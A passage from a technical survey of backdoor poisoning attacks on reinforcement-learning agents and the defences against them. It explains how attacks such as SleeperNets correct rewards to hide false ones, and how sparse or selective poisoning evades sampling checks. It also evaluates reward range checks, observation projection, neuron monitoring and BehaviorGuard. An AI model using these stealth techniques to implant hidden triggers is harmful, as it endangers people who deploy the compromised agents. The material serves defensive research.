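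Some methods that weakened the attacks on their own strengthened them when combined with SAM. On the simulated robots, SAM with weight clipping and spectral normalisation raised attack success to 42% and the clean return to 92%. Ma and colleagues suggest that clipping frees up capacity in an already trained network and SAM then helps embed the backdoor there. But the same combination left success at 24% on Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker, and at 69% on the classic tasks, no higher than with no method.

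## How does the choice of steps affect the agent's normal performance?

A backdoor attack can fail even if the backdoor works every time, because a victim who sees a poor clean return is unlikely to deploy the agent. Poisoning can lower the clean return through its effects on the rewards, the network's shared weights and the agent's experience during training, even though every poisoned step contains a trigger and ordinary play contains none.

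### How poisoned steps spill over into clean play

A learning algorithm estimates the value of an action partly from the value of the state that follows it. If a clean state leads to a triggered one, the false reward also counts towards the value of the clean state. The agent will overrate these earlier states if it obeys the trigger and receives bonuses, or underrate them if it ignores the trigger and receives penalties.

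The bonus an obedient agent receives at poisoned steps doesn't change which action is best if every action is equally likely to lead to a poisoned step, because all the values shift by the same amount. It becomes a problem when some actions lead to more poisoned steps than others, and selective poisoning can make that more likely. Suppose dangerous states make up 0.5% of training steps and the attacker poisons 0.03% of all steps. With uniform poisoning, an obedient agent gains on average 0.03% of the bonus per visit to any state. If the attacker poisons the same number of steps but only in dangerous states, 6% of visits to those states are poisoned, so the average gain there is 200 times as large. The agent then has a reason to seek out danger even when it sees no trigger. This is a calculation, and no one seems to have tested whether agents behave this way.

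Poisoning can also make the target action slightly more likely in clean states, because triggered and clean frames look so alike that an update on one can affect the other. Clean updates can erase a backdoor for the same reason. If the attacker selects states by attack value, the clean states most similar to the poisoned ones are those where taking the target action once does the most harm, although this matters less in states the agent rarely visits.

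Forced actions also do damage by changing what the agent experiences. If the attacker holds the paddle still and the agent loses a life, the agent gets less practice at the later stages of the game. Cui and colleagues note that in online training, one poisoned step can change the data the agent collects afterwards. Rathbun and colleagues say that forced actions also produce more conservative policies, perhaps because an agent that sometimes loses control near a hazard learns to keep its distance. This may be why, at BadRL's highest poisoning rate on Breakout, the agent kept more of its clean return when the attacker never forced actions. Showing the trigger during play can also disturb the agent's experience, because an agent that has learned the backdoor will respond with the attacker's target action.

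Poisoned steps usually replace clean ones, but losing the clean data seems to matter little. *Mind Your Data! Hiding Backdoors in Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compared replacing clean steps with adding poisoned steps to the full dataset. Its attack, BAFFLE, pairs the trigger with actions from an agent trained to minimise its return, and gives those actions a reward higher than 75% of the rewards in the dataset. The table shows the average loss of clean return over nine learning algorithms at a poisoning rate of 10%.

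| Task | Replacing clean steps | Adding poisoned steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 9.6% | 8.7% |
| Half-Cheetah (running robot) | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Walker2D (walking robot) | 3.0% | 5.6% |
| Carla-Lane (driving) | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Over all four tasks and poisoning rates of up to 40%, the two methods differed by only 0.9% on average.

These losses are small for such a high poisoning rate. In *TrojDRL*, poisoning 1.25% of steps stopped the agent from learning Breakout. The tasks and attacks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a fixed dataset clearly protects an offline agent in one way, because a poisoned step can't spoil the data that comes later.

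### How a bonus can make a longer path look better

Rathbun and colleagues use a small problem to show that false rewards can mislead an agent in clean states even if it learns the backdoor perfectly. From the starting state, the agent can take a fast path with one intermediate state or a slow path with two. It earns a reward of $c$ for reaching the finish and nothing for reaching the intermediate states.

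The attacker poisons each intermediate state with probability $\beta$ and pays a fixed bonus, also equal to $c$, for the target action. An agent that always obeys the trigger expects the following returns:

$$Q(\text{fast}) = \gamma\beta c + \gamma^2 c$$

$$Q(\text{slow}) = \gamma\beta c + \gamma^2\beta c + \gamma^3 c$$

The slow path delays the final reward by a step, which costs the agent a share $1-\gamma$ of it. But the slow path also gives the agent one more chance of a bonus, worth $\beta c$ on average. Subtracting the first line from the second gives $\gamma^2 c\,(\beta + \gamma - 1)$, so the slow path looks better when

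$$\gamma > 1 - \beta$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent prefers the slow path once the poisoning rate exceeds 1%. The table shows the expected returns for $c = 1$.

| Poisoning rate | Fast path | Slow path |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.980 | 0.970 |
| 0.5% | 0.985 | 0.980 |
| 1% | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 2% | 1.000 | 1.010 |

The 1% threshold applies only to this problem, where the finish is worth as much as the bonus. If the finish is worth $R$, the condition becomes $\beta c > (1-\gamma)R$. The threshold rises to 10% if the finish is worth ten times the bonus, and falls to 0.1% if it is worth a tenth of the bonus. Real tasks also have rewards along the way and paths that differ in more than length, so the example doesn't give a safe poisoning rate for any of them.

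The harm also depends on the task. A bonus on every poisoned step encourages the agent to prolong episodes, which is bad if it should finish quickly. In Breakout, where the agent already does well by staying alive, the same incentive may do little damage.

### Correcting the reward of the preceding step

SleeperNets prevents false rewards from flowing back by changing the reward of the step before each poisoned one. If the agent moves from a clean state to $s_t$, and the attacker adds the trigger to $s_t$, the preceding reward becomes

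$$r'_{t-1} = r_{t-1} + \gamma\left[V(s_t) - V(\delta(s_t))\right]$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the value of the state without the trigger, and $V(\delta(s_t))$ is its value with the trigger and the false reward. The correction reverses any change in value that the poisoning caused.

For example, suppose there is no discounting and the agent earns 2 on one step, 1 on the next and 7 over the rest of the episode. The return from the first of these steps is 10. The attacker poisons the second step, where the agent took the target action, using a bonus of 1 and full adjustment for future rewards. The false reward is 1 − 7 = −6, so the return from the triggered state is −6 + 7 = 1 instead of 8. Without a correction, the return from the first step would fall from 10 to 3, and the agent would learn to avoid a good action. The attacker therefore adds 8 − 1 = 7 to the first reward, making it 9, which restores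 the return to 10.

(The published pseudocode for SleeperNets doesn't quite match this formula. It subtracts the false reward but not the rewards that come after it, so in this example it would set the first reward to 16 and the return to 17. This looks like a slip in the pseudocode.)

Rathbun and colleagues prove that with this correction, every policy has the same value in every clean state as it would without poisoning, so the poisoning doesn't change which policy is best for the clean task. In the two-path problem, the fast path would be worth 0.980 and the slow one 0.970 at any poisoning rate.

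The result covers every policy, which matters because training passes through many imperfect policies before it reaches a good one. The proof for Q-Incept is weaker in this respect because, although the best policy keeps its value, other policies can look better than they are.

The correction relies on the finished episode for two reasons. SleeperNets estimates $V(s_t)$ by adding up the rewards that followed, which aren't known until the episode ends. The size of the false reward also depends on whether the agent took the target action, which is known only after the environment has given the preceding reward. An outer-loop attacker can edit that reward afterward, while an inner-loop attacker would have to predict the values and apply an average correction in advance.

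Limits on rewards can also prevent the attacker from offsetting the bonus given to a triggered step. Suppose a game's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the Q-Incept attacker raises the reward of a triggered step from 0 to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the preceding reward should fall by 0.99, but if it is already 0 it can't fall any further, and the bonus raises the returns of earlier steps with nothing to offset it. The theory in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks* avoids this by shrinking the bonus to an amount the preceding reward can offset, which here would be zero. The implemented attack instead uses the full bonus. According to the paper, this made the attack more successful and left the clean return at a similar level.

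The guarantee for SleeperNets doesn't cover leaks through the network, because it concerns the values of policies rather than how a network learns them. Rathbun and colleagues measured the clean return in the six environments where they compared SleeperNets with TrojDRL and BadRL-M. The table shows this return as a percentage of an unpoisoned agent's return, with the standard deviation in brackets. They capped the averages at 100%.

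| Environment | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 100% (24.1) | 97.7% (12.2) | 84.4% (6.7) |
| Qbert | 100% (12.9) | 100% (10.2) | 100% (12.6) |
| Bitcoin trading | 100% (18.5) | 100% (13.4) | 100% (11.5) |
| Safety Car | 96.5% (25.4) | 81.3% (30.9) | 83.6% (38.8) |
| Car Racing | 97.0% (6.3) | 26.6% (26.1) | 98.1% (9.9) |
| Highway Merge | 99.0% (0.4) | 91.4% (3.6) | 100% (0.0) |

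The largest difference is in Car Racing. Raising TrojDRL's bonus from 5 to 10 increased its attack success from 18% to 73% but cut its clean return from 96% to 27%. With the same bonus of 10, SleeperNets kept 97% of the clean return and had 100% attack success. This fits the theory, but SleeperNets also adds its triggers after the episode and adjusts the false reward to the expected future, and no experiment removes only the correction.

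The table doesn't show that selecting steps protects normal performance. BadRL-M, which selects states where a bad action does more harm, performed worse than TrojDRL on Breakout. It performed better on Car Racing and Highway Merge, but its backdoor mostly failed there, so the agent had learned less backdoor behavior that could affect clean play. On the TurtleBot3 robot, DGBA's clean success rate was about the same whether it selected steps or chose them at random.

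### Scattered and consecutive steps

An attacker with a fixed budget can spread the poisoned steps through an episode or put them in a row. A row of bonuses raises the value of the state just before it more than a single bonus would. With $\gamma = 0.99$, seven bonuses of 1 in a row are worth about 6.8 to an agent that takes the attacker's target action at each step. That could outweigh a difference in value between two actions that is too large for a single bonus of 1 to overcome.

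Poisoning consecutive steps can also interfere with SleeperNets' correction, because the reward that the attacker needs to correct may itself be false. When steps are chosen at random at a rate of 0.5%, the step after a poisoned one is also poisoned only about once in 200 times. Consecutive poisoning would be more common with a rule that selects neighbouring steps, as a strict ranking by advantage can.

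Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, poisoned several rewards in a row. Their agent assigned incoming jobs to ten virtual machines in a simulated cloud-computing service. It used a version of DQN with a memory of earlier observations, and the trigger was a pattern spread over four to six observations. Once the pattern was complete, the attacker replaced each reward $r$, between 0 and 1, with $1 - r$ for the next few steps, so that better decisions earned lower rewards.

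The experiments covered four triggers, each with a different number of altered rewards. The averages below are over five job arrival rates. An attack counts as successful here if performance fell when the trigger appeared.

| Altered rewards in a row | Clean performance | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| 4 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| 6 | 96.6% | 96.0% |
| 7 | 96.8% | 99.0% |

Clean performance was slightly better with the shorter runs, and Yu and colleagues conclude that a longer attack does more harm to ordinary scheduling. The evidence for this is weak because the triggers also differed in length and complexity. Their poisoning rate counts trigger observations, not altered rewards, so a longer run could mean more false rewards in total. They also didn't test the same number of altered rewards scattered through the episode. Still, the results show that a few consecutive false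 rewards don't necessarily ruin normal performance, at least in this task.

Cui and colleagues argue that consecutive reward changes can push the policy severely off course, and say the offline attack by Gong and colleagues can flip rewards at consecutive or scattered steps. But that description doesn't match Gong and colleagues' paper, *Mind Your Data!*, in which the attack poisons single steps chosen at random. The paper does compare scattered and consecutive steps, but for showing the trigger after training.

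In that comparison, Gong and colleagues showed the trigger for 20 steps of a 1,000-step episode, either in one block or once every 50 steps. The single block reduced the return by 63% on Hopper, 54% on Half-Cheetah and 65% on Walker2D, while the scattered triggers reduced it by 28%, 13% and 15%. A robot can often recover from one bad movement but not from 20 in a row. These results can help an attacker choose when to show the trigger, but we can't infer from them which arrangement of poisoned training steps best preserves clean return.

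### Raising the poisoning rate on a real robot

DGBA shows the shared network's effect more clearly because it uses no false rewards or forced actions and adds its triggers only after the agent has collected its experience. Any damage to clean navigation must therefore come from the attacker's separate update, which changes weights the robot also uses for normal driving.

Huang and colleagues tested the attack at three poisoning rates on the TurtleBot3. The unpoisoned robot reached its goal in 91.1% of trials.

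| Poisoning rate | Attack success | Clean success |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.5% | 89.1% |
| 10% | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| 15% | 89.4% | 81.6% |

Raising the poisoning rate from 5% to 10% increased attack success by 5.2 percentage points and lowered clean success by 1.8. Raising it from 10% to 15% increased attack success by only 0.7 points and lowered clean success by another 5.7. An attacker who cares about both would have little reason to go beyond 10% in this experiment.

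Tripling the rate also makes the attacker go further down the ranking by absolute advantage and poison scenes where the robot's actions mattered less. The extra damage could therefore come from the larger number of poisoned images or from the kind of scenes they show. It could also be partly chance. The number of trials is unknown, but even with 100 at each rate, a gap of 7.5 points between the lowest and highest rates would not be strong evidence of a real difference.

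### What an average return can hide

In the BAFFLE experiments, the average loss at a 10% poisoning rate was 3.4% over the four tasks, but the BEAR algorithm lost about 35% of its return on Hopper. The losses were below 6.1% in the other 35 combinations of task and algorithm. BEAR's results on Hopper also vary a lot without poisoning, so the attack may not explain the whole loss. Still, a victim who used BEAR could see a much larger loss than the average.

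Training runs with different random seeds can vary just as much. With 5% of steps poisoned on Highway Merge, SleeperNets had an average clean return of 77.4% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 36.3 points. Two runs at about 98% and one at about 36% would give these figures. In that case, the attack would have barely affected normal performance in two runs and severely reduced it in the third, and no run would have been close to the average.

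The attacks are also hard to rank with so few runs. On Safety Car, SleeperNets' clean return was 15 points higher than TrojDRL's, but the standard deviations were 25 and 31 points. For TrojDRL on Car Racing, Rathbun and colleagues give a standard deviation of 26 points in one table and 62 in another for the same average. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks*, Q-Incept agents scored 583 on Pacman with 0.3% of steps poisoned and 457 with 0.1%. Less poisoning should not make the agent play worse, so much of that difference may be chance.

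Rare failures are the hardest to detect. If a backdoored agent fails completely in one clean episode out of 100, its average return falls by only about 1%, far less than the usual variation between runs. Testing may also miss the failures entirely, since an agent that completes 100 clean episodes without failing could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. A 3% failure rate hardly matters in a video game, but a self-driving car that crashed on 3% of its trips would be dangerous.

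The type of failure matters too. The TurtleBot3's clean success rate doesn't distinguish between hitting something and failing to reach the goal in time, so two robots with a success rate of 89% could behave very differently if one sometimes runs out of time and the other sometimes drives into a wall.

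## What can a defender see when only a few steps are poisoned?

A defender who checks only the average clean return may miss a backdoor, so a careful defender will also examine the training data and the trained agent. Sparse poisoning makes altered steps hard to find in a sample of the data, but it protects the attacker much less if the defender checks every step or tests the agent itself.

### Inspecting a random sample

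Suppose an attacker alters 300 steps in a run of 10 million, a poisoning rate of 0.003%. A defender who inspects 10,000 steps at random will come across 0.3 altered steps on average. If the poisoning rate is $\beta$ and the defender inspects $n$ steps, the chance of seeing at least one altered step is

$$1-(1-\beta)^n$$

which is about 26% here. The sample needed for a 95% chance is roughly $3/\beta$. The table applies this to some of the published poisoning rates.

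| Poisoning rate | Altered steps in 10 million | Average number in a sample of 10,000 | Chance of seeing at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 300 | 0.3 | 26% | 100,000 |
| 0.025% | 2,500 | 2.5 | 92% | 12,000 |
| 0.3% | 30,000 | 30 | Almost 100% | 1,000 |
| 5% | 500,000 | 500 | Almost 100% | 60 |

These figures assume the inspector recognises an altered step on sight. A person might notice a grey square in a Breakout frame, but could easily overlook one odd number in a list of sensor readings. An inspector who recognises only half of the altered steps needs a sample twice as large.

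Automatic checks can cover all 10 million steps, but false alarms become a problem. A test that catches every altered step and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones would produce 300 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Inspecting the data later also requires a saved copy, because PPO discards each batch after using it.

### Looking first where the attacker would look

An attacker who uses a score to choose which steps to poison may make them easier to find, because the poisoned steps cluster in a part of the data that the defender can also identify. This is an inference that no published study seems to have tested.

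Suppose the 300 altered steps all come from the 5% of steps with the highest scores. A defender who can compute the same score needs to search only those 500,000 steps. A random sample of 10,000 of them contains six altered steps on average, and the chance of seeing at least one is 99.8%. The chance is still 97% if the defender's ranking differs from the attacker's and only 60% of the altered steps fall in the defender's top 5%.

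The idea suits BadRL best, because its poisoning rate is very low and its score depends only on the task. The defender owns the task and can probably estimate action values at least as well as the attacker. But attack value also depends on the target action, which the defender doesn't know. If there are four possible actions, the defender could make a list for each and search them all. Together the lists would cover at most 20% of the data, so 10,000 steps sampled from them would contain at least 1.5 altered steps on average, and the chance of seeing at least one would be about 78%.

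Scores based on advantage are harder to reproduce because they change with every batch, so the defender would have to save the agent's value estimates along with the data. Some attackers also overwrite the action and reward that gave a step its high score. Against SleeperNets, which picks steps at random, searching the highest-scoring clean steps would work no better than searching anywhere else.

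However, false rewards can also produce high scores. In the earlier example of SleeperNets' reward correction, the attacker lowered a triggered state's return from 8 to 1. If the network still gave the triggered state the same value as the clean one, its temporal-difference error there would be −7. The error would shrink as the agent learned the backdoor, so a defender would have the best chance of spotting it early on.

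In *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Qiu, Zhao and Li argue the opposite, that concentrating changes on steps with large temporal-difference errors makes poisoning harder to detect. Their attack has no trigger. It adds noise to an offline dataset in proportion to each step's error, to make the trained agent perform badly. They reason that an attacker who spreads noise evenly needs a lot of it, which shifts the statistics of the whole dataset. They say in the abstract that the attack evades statistical and spectral defences, but their experiments measure only the agent's return.

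Both arguments could be right. Concentrated changes may disturb the dataset's overall statistics less but still be easier for a defender to find by ranking the steps by error.

### Checking every reward

The simplest check on rewards is to flag any that the task could not have produced. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* describes a rule that marks a reward as adversarial if it lies below the task's minimum or above its maximum. If the defender knows the true limits, the rule never flags an honest reward. It takes so little compute that the defender can run it on every step and catch even one impossible reward in 10 million.

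On Qbert, where normal rewards lie between 0 and 1, TrojDRL and SleeperNets inserted rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that SleeperNets' false rewards can grow without limit and that a victim who scans for outliers may find them. SleeperNets can also leave two suspicious rewards for each poisoned step, because it changes the preceding reward as well. In the earlier example, the attacker changed rewards of 2 and 1 to 9 and −6. If no step in that task could earn less than 0 or more than 5, the rule would flag both false rewards.

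The reward limits should come from the definition of the task. A defender who estimates them from the training data may include the attacker's rewards in the estimate, or flag a legitimate reward just because it is rare.

Many training programs already clip rewards for reasons other than security, replacing any value outside a permitted range with the nearest permitted value. On Qbert, for example, a reward of 6 becomes 1 and a reward of −5 becomes 0. Clipping can weaken an attack, but it doesn't detect one. It made SleeperNets unreliable on Frogger, though the attack still worked on Breakout. Clipping has no effect on Q-Incept, whose rewards are already within the range.

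### Comparing the record with what happened

A false reward of 1 may be within the normal range but wrong for its step. A defender who has the task's reward function can recompute each step's reward from the state, the action and the next state, then compare it with the stored reward.

The same idea works for observations and actions. SleeperNets and Q-Incept both edit the record after the episode. If the environment ran on a separate machine and kept its own log of what it sent and received, every edited step would differ from that log, no matter which steps the attacker chose or how few. This works only if the attacker can't change both copies. It is an inference from how these attacks work, and none of the papers tests it.

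A defender can't detect the attack in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* from a log, because the simulator is malicious. It adds the trigger to some observations, and if the agent doesn't respond with the target action, it replaces the agent's actions with random ones for several steps. The agent learns that ignoring the trigger leads to bad results. The victim's code correctly computes every reward from what the simulator did, so the rewards stay within the range and the simulator's log matches the training data.

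With 1% of steps poisoned, this attack succeeded 92% to 98% of the time on three simulated robots. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues expect it to be very hard to detect during training, especially without many false alarms. A defender with a second, trusted simulator could replay the agent's actions from the same starting states and look for differences. That should work if the two simulators otherwise behave identically, but few victims will have a second simulator like that.

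### Guarantees that depend on the number of changes

Some defences for offline reinforcement learning aim to guarantee a limit on how much an attacker could have changed the result, without looking for altered steps. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers every dataset that an attacker could produce by adding, deleting or altering up to $r$ steps. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues) certifies policies against an attacker who may have altered some of the recorded episodes in any way.

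Sparse poisoning should help the defender, because a guarantee against poisoning has to cover fewer changes. How much it helps depends on whether the guarantee is stated in steps or episodes. If 10 million steps come from 10,000 episodes, 300 altered steps are only 0.003% of the steps but may affect 300 episodes, or 3% of them, so a guarantee stated in episodes would have to allow for a much larger share.

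### Cleaning what the agent sees

Someone who downloads a trained agent may never see its training data, but they can still test or protect the agent. A working backdoor makes the agent respond to the trigger whether the attacker poisoned 300 training steps or 300,000, so the poisoning rate matters much less to these defences.

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, remove the trigger from the observation before the agent sees it. The defender first runs the agent in an environment known to be free of triggers and collects $n$ observations, ideally one per episode. Next, the defender works out the directions in which these observations vary. In Breakout, for example, the ball and paddle move, while some corners of the screen always look the same. If $u_1,\dots,u_d$ are the $d$ directions with the most variation, the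 defender replaces each new observation $s$ with

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} u_i u_i^{\top} s$$

This keeps the part of $s$ that lies along those directions and drops the rest, so it removes any trigger that changes only pixels that never vary in clean play.

The defence comes with a guarantee, which assumes that:

- the trigger lies entirely in the directions the defender drops
- small changes in an observation cause only small changes in the agent's action probabilities
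- triggered observations are not too large on average
- clean observations rarely take extreme values

If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of clean observations in direction $i$, and $L$ limits how quickly the action probabilities can change, then with high probability the cleaned agent loses at most

$$\frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i>d}\lambda_i}+\varepsilon$$

of return, even when the trigger is present. The first term is the cost of dropping real information. The second, $\varepsilon$, comes from estimating the directions with limited data, and halving it takes four times as many observations.

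The guarantee is loose for long tasks. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the fraction in front of the square root is 10,000 times $L$, while the largest possible return is 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The guarantee is then useful only if the dropped directions contain almost no variation.

The experiments were more encouraging than the formula. In a version of Boxing where the agent reads 32 numbers from the game's memory, the trigger used a number that is always zero in clean play. In Breakout, it was a 6-by-6-pixel square. The cleaned agents recovered normal performance with at most 24 observations in Boxing and tens of thousands in Breakout. A Breakout observation contains 28,224 numbers, which explains much of the difference. *ORAN-DEFEND* uses 2,048 clean states by default for its mobile-network controller, but reports full recovery with 8.

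The defender also has to choose how many directions to keep. Bharti and colleagues kept about 20,000 in Breakout. The defence removed information the agent needed when they kept fewer, and let some of the trigger through when they kept more. They acknowledge as limitations that the defence needs clean interactions and assumes the trigger stays within the dropped directions.

### Watching the network's neurons

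Vyas and colleagues looked for signs of the trigger inside the network. They recorded the activity of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes of a LavaWorld task and calculated a normal range for it, such as the 2nd to 98th percentiles. The detector counts how many activations fall outside the range during an episode and raises an alarm if the count passes a threshold. The defender can then switch to a fallback, such as handing control of a car to a person.

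The best version detected 92% of episodes with a trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of those without one. It needs access to the network's internal activity and a supply of clean episodes, but it doesn't need examples of the trigger or much computation.

The way the threshold was chosen weakens this evidence. Vyas and colleagues tried 80 thresholds in each of nine ranges and picked the best based on episodes that included triggers. A real defender wouldn't have those episodes and might choose a worse threshold. The experiment also used only one backdoored agent in one small grid world.

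Even a false alarm rate of 3% could be too high where triggers are rare. If one episode in 1,000 contains a trigger, the detector will raise about 31 alarms per 1,000 episodes, and on average fewer than one will be real.

### Watching the agent's actions

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, monitor the probabilities that the agent assigns to its actions. From clean runs, the defender calculates the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of the probability of each action $k$. At each later step $t$, the defender computes a drift score:

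$$\text{BDS}_t=\frac{1}{2}\sum_k\left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon}\right)^2$$

Here $p_{t,k}$ is the current probability of action $k$, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose there are four actions, each with a mean probability of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If every probability is one standard deviation from its mean, the score is 2. If the agent gives one action a probability of 0.95 and splits the rest evenly among the other three, the score is about 33.

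The defender scores a whole run by combining its average drift score with the share of its steps that have unusual scores. The defender flags the run if the result is above the 95th percentile for clean runs, so about 5% of clean runs should also be flagged. On four Atari games, the area under the detection curve was above 0.90, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The defence can also intervene during play. After five high drift scores in a row, it replaces the agent's action half the time with the action most common at the same point in clean runs. The table shows average returns for agents backdoored with TrojDRL.

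| Game | No trigger, undefended | No trigger, defended | Trigger, undefended | Trigger, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 465 | 33 | 518 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 775 | 114 | 783 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 1,673 | 141 | 1,656 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 18.5 | 2.1 | 18.2 |

The recovery is almost complete in Seaquest and apparently more than complete in the other games. Oddly, the defended Breakout agent did better with the trigger than without it. Yu and colleagues attribute such gains to a regularising effect, but they don't show why replacing actions would improve play.

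BehaviorGuard also worked against an attack that keeps its rewards within the normal range, so a range check can't detect it. On a scale where 1 means full recovery, BehaviorGuard scored 1.09. Two older defences, SHINE and BIRD, which reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the agent, scored 0.72 and 0.64. BehaviorGuard needed about 19 minutes of preparation and slowed play by about 18%.

Yu and colleagues also tested the projection defence by Bharti and colleagues. On Breakout, the defence largely neutralised the trigger, with the agent's return at 212 without the trigger and 221 with it, but it also halved normal performance. For the timing comparison, Yu and colleagues built the projection from 10 episodes of at most 2,000 steps each. If they did the same here, they used at most 20,000 observations, while Bharti and colleagues used up to 36,864. This difference could explain the worse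 result.

It is less clear whether BehaviorGuard can find a backdoor before anyone uses the trigger. Yu and colleagues say that backdoored agents behave slightly differently even in clean play, but they also describe them as indistinguishable from clean agents on normal inputs. If the baseline comes from clean runs of the suspect agent, it already includes any permanent change in that agent's behaviour, and only the response to a trigger will stand out. If it comes from another agent, the defender needs one that is known to be clean. Yu and colleagues add that the baseline may need recalibration when conditions change, and that they haven't tested attackers who deliberately keep drift low.

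A defender can also search for the trigger before deployment. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) does this for competitive games, where an opponent's moves can set off the backdoor. It searches for such moves from several random starting positions, and in one test it found every backdoor when it used at least three positions.

Some published attacks have withstood particular defences, so an agent that passes one of these checks may still have a backdoor.

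### Isolating the training system

Cleaning observations and monitoring neurons or actions all require trigger-free experience. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues point out that a victim with a malicious simulator can't get this experience from it. The victim may be able to collect it in the real world instead. Bharti and colleagues suggest test-driving a car for a few days in an enclosed facility, although similar tests would be slow and expensive for many tasks.

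The SleeperNets and Q-Incept papers recommend isolating training systems so that attackers can't easily reach them. Isolation would protect the stored record from outside editing, but it wouldn't help a victim who installs a doctored simulator on the isolated machine. For that case, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues advise using open-source or in-house simulators, whose code the victim can inspect, though they caution that inspection can still miss malicious code.
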